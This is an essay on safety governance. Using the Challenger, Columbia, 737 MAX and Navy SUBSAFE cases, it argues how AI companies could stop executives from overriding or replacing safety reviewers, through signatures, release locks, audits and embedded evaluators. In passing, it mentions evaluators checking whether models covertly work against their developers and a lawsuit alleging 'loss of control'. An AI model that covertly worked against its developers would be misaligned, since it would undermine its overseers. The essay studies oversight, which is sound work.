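On 1 February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, with all seven of its crew. Foam insulation had struck the wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers again had to prove that the flight was in danger. The safety office could do little to help them. It depended on the shuttle programme for its money and much of its information, so it could repeat or dispute the programme's analysis but had few means of producing a better one.

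The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a culture "straining to hold together the vestiges" of a once strong programme, though it had expected a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the "silent" one of 1986. Warwick reports in FlightGlobal that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control all technical requirements and every waiver of them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member. A separate safety organisation would control safety oversight at every level. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own project's launch constraint six times without convincing someone who was not responsible for keeping the boosters on schedule.

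Carrying out the recommendations also depended on NASA's leaders. In a statement published by SpaceRef, some of the outside experts who reviewed the agency's return to flight wrote that much of the workforce understood what had to change, but that leadership failures had made the work slower and more expensive.

### Boeing employees who approved for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do part of the work. At Boeing, these employees are called Authorized Representatives. Boeing pays them, but they act for the agency when they check whether a system or design meets FAA requirements. They know the aircraft far better than a government inspector could, and the FAA doesn't have to employ a second set of specialists. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max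 Debacle*, this kind of delegation is almost universal in aircraft manufacturing.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. DeFazio and Larsen, the two Democratic congressmen who led the main investigation, wrote to colleagues that Boeing had told the FAA at least twice that pilots' manuals did not need to mention MCAS, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. But it activated during normal flight on both aircraft. The FAA had the formal authority to require the manuals to mention MCAS, but it relied on Boeing for information about what the software did.

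The investigation found that some Authorized Representatives did not give the FAA important information about the aircraft, and in some cases one raised a concern only within Boeing, according to AirInsight. When the FAA's own experts did object, its managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", as quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Outside review is therefore of limited use if the company can appeal to the reviewer's boss.

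Boeing had evidence of the problem two years before the first crash. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. These figures measure what employees felt, and don't show that pressure led anyone to approve an unsafe part. But a company that relies on employees to object should be alarmed when that many respondents are afraid to report pressure. After both crashes, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on its delegated staff, in June 2019 and March 2020, Claims Journal (2020) reported.

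The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) lists "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers" among the causes of the 737 MAX crashes, along with secretive management and "grossly insufficient" FAA oversight. A veto for Boeing's engineers would not have helped where they were wrong. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the final report, so its emphasis may be partisan.

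### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The US Navy lost the submarine Thresher on 10 April 1963, with 129 people on board. It probably sank because a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. During its last shipyard stay, workers had used a new ultrasonic test to check as many similar joints as they could without delaying the vessel. They tested 145 of about 3,000 and found 14% substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints on Thresher could have been weak.

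The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. Sullivan (2003) described it to a congressional committee nine months after the loss of Columbia, in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor.

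The manager of each submarine programme, who is also responsible for its cost and schedule, collects the evidence for certification and presents it to a senior official. For a new submarine, this is the executive in charge of submarine programmes, and for one leaving a major overhaul, it is the deputy commander for undersea warfare. The manager needs the agreement of a technical authority and the SUBSAFE office, and representatives of both must attend. Any of them can stop the certification until the Navy has resolved the problem. The certifying official must also discuss any dissent, whereas at NASA dissent never reached the people who made the final decision. After sea trials, the Navy reviews the submarine again before clearing it for unrestricted use.

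Only designated technical experts, not the programme manager, can waive a requirement. Each can do so only within a defined field and is personally accountable for the decision. The Navy's office for ship design and engineering, which Sullivan headed, has final authority over the requirements.

The Navy also requires "objective quality evidence", such as weld records, test results and forms signed by the person who did the work. Without it, Sullivan said, the Navy cannot certify a submarine, even if skilled people did the work perfectly. Under this rule, Boisjoly's lack of data would have supported his objection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, allows executives to act before a review is finished.

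| | Challenger | Boeing 737 MAX | SUBSAFE in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouched for safety | Thiokol's managers, for their own product | Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and the FAA itself | The programme manager, with the agreement of two independent offices |
| Who could set an objection aside | Thiokol's managers | Boeing's managers or the FAA's | Nobody, until the Navy had resolved it |
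| Who could waive a requirement | The booster project's own manager | The FAA, whose managers could overrule its experts | Technical experts outside the programme |

### SUBSAFE's record, and what it can't prove

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the roughly forty years from then until Sullivan testified, it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board. The Navy had never lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification. Scorpion was not certified, and Sullivan said the evidence suggested a cause that the programme would not have prevented.

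The drop is too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE may not account for all of it. Submarines and crew training also changed enormously between 1915 and 2003. If most of the sixteen losses came early, the rate may already have fallen before SUBSAFE began. The programme's power was also limited. Five years after it began, the Navy was still sending uncertified submarines to sea, including Scorpion on its last voyage.

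The Navy also had to work to keep its rules effective. In the mid-1980s, after a series of faults, it found that success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat firm standards as goals. Vaughan found much the same at NASA, although the Navy's rules were far better. Audits by an independent safety and quality office, which the Navy had set up in 1985, helped uncover the decline, and the loss of Challenger then made the Navy's own review more urgent. Staff now have annual training in which they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Many designers and senior managers also go to sea on the trials of submarines they have worked on, so they share the danger more directly than most executives in other industries do.

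These differences make it hard to say which part of SUBSAFE matters most. The Navy has an independent safety office, strict evidence rules, military discipline and no commercial competitors. It also checks for a danger it understands well. An inspector can compare a weld with a written standard, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether an AI model will deceive its users. NASA began studying the Navy's methods in August 2002, six months before it lost Columbia, which suggests that even an organisation with similar engineering problems could not adopt them quickly.

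The way these cases were selected also limits what we can conclude from them. Investigators examined Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX because people died. They had much less reason to examine launches that went well after managers overruled an engineer, or that managers quietly postponed because an engineer objected. If engineers object to many safe launches, overruling them may usually do no harm, but we cannot estimate from three disasters how often it does. SUBSAFE attracts attention because of its good record. Sullivan named the people who can stop a certification but gave no example of anyone who had done so against a superior's wishes.

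## Which arrangements make a safety authority hard to override or remove?

A safety authority needs protection from being both overruled and replaced, because an executive who is barred from doing one can still do the other. The manager of a US Navy submarine programme cannot certify a vessel without the safety office's agreement or replace the office's staff. The chief executive of an AI company can usually launch a model without the agreement of the company's safety staff, and can also replace them.

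### When an override pays

In *Armed Servants* (2003), a study of how civilians control the military, Feaver treats civilian leaders as a principal, who wants something done, and the military as an agent, which may have other preferences. In his account, officers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish them for disobeying. Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that the principal must also decide how closely to monitor the agent, and is likely to monitor less closely when monitoring is more burdensome.

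The theory fits an AI company fairly well if the board is the principal and the chief executive is the agent. Safety staff then do much of the monitoring. But they work for the chief executive, whereas a general can't dismiss the civilians who oversee him. A version adapted to AI companies therefore has to account for what the chief executive would lose by replacing someone who objects.

Suppose a leader gains *G* by overriding an objection. If someone who can punish her finds out, which happens with probability *d*, she loses *P*, so her expected loss is *dP*. She could instead replace the objector and get approval from the successor, but she would lose *R* through severance pay, bad press and angry colleagues. The objector's authority holds only if *G* is smaller than both *dP* and *R*.

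In an invented example, the leader gains *G* = 100 by going ahead and loses *P* = 300 if she is detected. If the chance of detection is 0.2, her expected loss is 60, so she goes ahead. If it is 0.5, her expected loss is 150 and she gives way, provided that she would also lose more than 100 by replacing the objector. If that loss, *R*, is only 40, she replaces the objector and comes out 60 ahead. Doubling the penalty to 600 wouldn't change this, because she no longer risks the penalty.

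With these values, the leader gives way only if the chance of detection is above one in three. If a flagship model is worth 400 to her, even certain detection won't deter her, since the penalty is only 300. An arrangement that works for routine releases can therefore fail for the most valuable ones.

*P* has to be the punishment a leader actually expects. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two generals they consider clearly insubordinate. President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, but Colin Powell kept his post after helping to defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, but he was back in five days, so other chief executives may not greatly fear their boards.

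The calculation assumes that the reviewer objects, but a reviewer who expects to lose his job may keep quiet, leaving no override to detect. It includes only two options for the leader, who could also loosen the rule beforehand or give reviewers too little time to find anything. It also leaves out leaders who would hold back because they agreed with the objection, or go ahead because they badly underestimated the chance of discovery. The penalty comes after the launch, when the harm may be irreversible. The calculation also doesn't consider whether the objection was correct, so an arrangement that protects reviewers very well could still produce bad decisions.

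The table shows how six arrangements change the leader's options.

| Arrangement | Effect on the leader | How she might still get her way |
|---|---|---|
| No release without a signature | She can't launch just because a review is unfinished | Order staff to launch unsigned, or call the release a small update |
| Two parties hold the keys to a release | She needs the other party's cooperation | Have engineers bypass the lock |
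| Outsiders appoint, dismiss and pay reviewers | Replacing an objector costs more (higher *R*) | Influence the outsiders |
| Reviewers and auditors see test results directly | She can't easily hide a bad result (higher *d*) | Limit which tests staff run |
| Written reasons for an override go to outsiders | She can't override quietly (higher *d*) | Give vague reasons |
| A court or regulator enforces the rules | She loses more (higher *P*), or can't launch at all (no *G*) | Weaken the rules first |

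### No signature, no release

OpenAI's leadership may decide on a launch before the Safety Advisory Group has finished its review. If the company required the group's signature, an unfinished review would have the same effect as a refusal. The chief executive would have to wait, persuade the reviewers, or order somebody to launch without the signature. That order would be hard to explain afterwards, because even people who don't understand the tests can see that a signature is missing.

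A company could make its safety approval rule harder to break by encrypting a finished model so that its public servers load the model only after both the product team and the safety reviewers enter a code. An executive could still tell engineers to bypass the lock, but she would have to involve several people, any of whom might refuse or report her. Someone outside management would have to control the replacement of lost codes, or she could have new ones issued. Coded locks on nuclear weapons likewise give control to whoever holds the codes. A developer would have trouble keeping such a lock on a copy it delivers to the military, since few commanders would accept a system that a company's employees could disable.

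OpenAI has a fair reason for its current rule, since reviewers who can block a launch by doing nothing never have to defend a refusal. A deadline would solve most of this problem. The reviewers might have 21 days to sign, refuse with reasons, or ask the board for more time. If they did none of these, the decision would pass to the board rather than the chief executive.

A binding signature could also let a less careful rival take the lead. This risk grows with the length of the delay. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra within about seven weeks of the planned launch, and a delay of that length would use up only part of a lead measured in months. But if two companies are level and the reviewers at the more careful one want another six months, the objection is strong, at least until the law holds both to the same standard.

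Even then, the company can bar the chief executive from overruling the reviewers. The reviewers can judge whether the model meets the company's standard, and if it doesn't, the board can decide whether a rival's progress justifies a written exception to release it anyway. Without this separation, executives will be tempted to press reviewers to call a model safe when their real reason for releasing it is that a competitor is close behind.

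### Who appoints and pays the reviewers?

Yoshino and Lemos recommend oversight bodies that have irrevocable funding and control their own membership, with members who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. If a leader does get to choose new members, staggered terms slow her down. On a five-member committee where one term ends each year, she needs at least two years to install a majority, by which time the model in dispute will be out of date. Secure funding matters because an executive who can't dismiss the reviewers might instead cut their staff, leaving them with their votes but much less information.

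A rule against dismissing reviewers without cause protects them only if someone other than the executives decides what counts as cause. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, says the company told her that she had accessed an executive's email inbox. By her account, reported in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI stands by the dismissals. Whoever is right, many employees who handle sensitive material will at some point make a mistake that an employer determined to dismiss them could cite as cause.

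The visible consequences for OpenAI so far have been an open letter and some weeks of bad publicity. Even if the company had good grounds, executives elsewhere may conclude that they can replace a troublesome researcher with little harm to their company.

Giving safety reviewers a veto could lead executives to choose worse ones. A chief executive has little to lose by appointing a brilliant and cautious adviser if she is free to ignore the advice. If the post carries a veto, she has reason to prefer somebody who seldom objects, and the company may end up with a reviewer who could stop a launch but fails to notice reasons to do so. This is a good argument against giving a veto to a group that executives appoint, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. It is weaker if outsiders appoint the veto holder, though they may also choose badly. A company can also have executives choose an expert group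 to advise and outsiders choose a small committee with a veto. OpenAI's rules come close to this, although most of the directors who choose its committee are not outsiders.

Reviewers who are hard to dismiss may become unaccountable. They may refuse too often, because people will blame them if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but rarely if they hold back a useful one. Fixed terms, published reasons and an appeal to the full board would reduce this danger. The military comparison is of limited help here. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes the democratic claim that civilians who are less expert are "still rightfully in charge". In a democracy, that right comes from elections. Nobody elected a company's reviewers or its chief executive, so the claim supports giving the last word to a legislature or a public regulator more than to either of them.

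### Auditors who report to the board

Independent reviewers usually know less about a model than the people who built it, and a committee that relies on executives for its information can't use a veto well. But the builders' knowledge is limited too. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, says they are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. The lack of good tests is therefore a reason to be cautious about everyone's judgment, including the executives'. The more practical problem is that outsiders may never see the existing evidence.

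Large companies often separate the people who take risks from those who check them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the usual system, the Three Lines Model. Teams that build and sell the product form the first line and carry the main responsibility for its risks. Risk specialists, the second line, advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors, the third line, check how well the company manages its risks and report directly to the board. For example, a chief risk officer might tell directors that a model poses little cyber risk, and the head of audit would tell them whether to trust the method behind that claim.

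An internal audit team that reports to the board limits a chief executive's control over what the board hears. Schuett suggests that auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company follows its safety framework only superficially. Employees who feared retaliation could also report concerns to them. When he wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have such a team. He acknowledges that audits would slow decisions, that few people understand both auditing and AI, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. His proposal would give directors better information, but they would still have to be willing to act on it.

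*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance. Governance audits, which would cover release approvals and the controls on overrides, are the cheapest of the three and stay valid longest, because decision rights change less often than models do. A company could also start them without waiting for better tests of dangerous abilities. But the paper cites a figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days, so a company that audited its governance once a year could launch three models between audits.

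Outside assessments of AI companies have mostly not examined whether executives can override or remove a safety authority. The 2025 comparison of twelve companies' safety frameworks scored governance based on what the companies had written. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had helped to test its models, and that outside assessors had received early and final versions of its o3 model. This is useful evidence about testing, but it doesn't show whether executives acted on the results. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers comply with their frameworks.

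### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with about as much access as employees have. They would watch models in training, follow deployment decisions, talk to staff, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. This access would make it much harder for an executive to hide an override from them.

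Anthropic chose Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of their terms.

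| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks | Employee-like access; METR publishes its results |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Test models and their safeguards | Anthropic pays; access and reporting were unsettled in September |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
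| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Examine OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's programme has credible evaluators, and no law required it. But as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They might well discover a dangerous model without learning that executives had overruled a reviewer. Transluce may get closer to checking this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

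The evaluators' contact with staff is also limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee whose objection executives had rejected therefore probably couldn't tell Apollo about it without the company knowing. If OpenAI won't formally confirm what an employee said, Apollo can publish it only after establishing it independently, though it may disclose the refusal. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also said, as Anthropic had in September, that the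 industry has no standards for this kind of work.

Both companies have also tried to influence what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two unnamed people, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Companies have secrets to protect, but a right to approve the whole report would also let them remove embarrassing findings.

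Evaluators may also censor themselves to keep their access. METR and Redwood Research visited OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face breach. According to Reuters, they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they had planned to spend two days there and needed six, over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

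Money creates a similar dependence. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. Accenture, by contrast, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has much more to lose than METR if it angers Anthropic.

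A METR study of Anthropic, published in November, is the best example so far of what deep access can achieve. In a project separate from the embedding promise, Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff. METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled drew partly on unreleased models, which outsiders couldn't have examined. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Her conclusion is one researcher's reading, but it let the public ask whether the company was following its rules.

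Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His reasons are plausible, but he is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A co-founder would be hard to dismiss, which protects him if he objects to a launch, but he is hardly independent of the company.

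### Written reasons and outside enforcement

If executives had to send their written reasons for rejecting a safety recommendation to someone outside the company, outsiders could learn of the rejection without a leak. An executive could still give vague or false reasons, but it is often easier to prove that a statement is false than that a judgment about risk was bad. Yoshino and Lemos would require companies to respond publicly even to advice they may lawfully reject. OpenAI could adopt a weaker version and still leave the final decision to its chief executive. It could send every rejected recommendation and the full reasons, in confidence, to the board's safety committee and California's attorney general, perhaps ten days before the launch. Confidentiality would answer most of the company's concerns about trade secrets.

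The people who receive the reasons also need some power to act on them. A $1 million fine under California's SB 53 wouldn't outweigh an illegal launch worth $100 million, even if detection were certain, though the EU's much larger fines might. A court order to halt the release takes away the gain itself and, if it comes before the launch, also prevents the harm, which a fine can't do.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, and it is unclear how far the case rests on OpenAI's own framework. But the suit makes the threat of punishment more credible, and it could reveal what reviewers advised before the incidents.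 OpenAI also can't replace Bonta, who is more accountable than a company committee because he answers to voters.

A government client such as the Pentagon can't dismiss a developer's reviewers, but it can buy from another developer, so *R* is its cost of changing suppliers. That cost is lower now that OpenAI and Google have both accepted "all lawful uses". On a classified network, *d* is also small, and *P* is usually no more than the end of the contract.

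Written reasons could still work if they went to people with security clearances outside the Pentagon's chain of command, such as members of the congressional armed services committees. Congress controls the Pentagon's budget, so it could punish a breach in ways that no supplier can.
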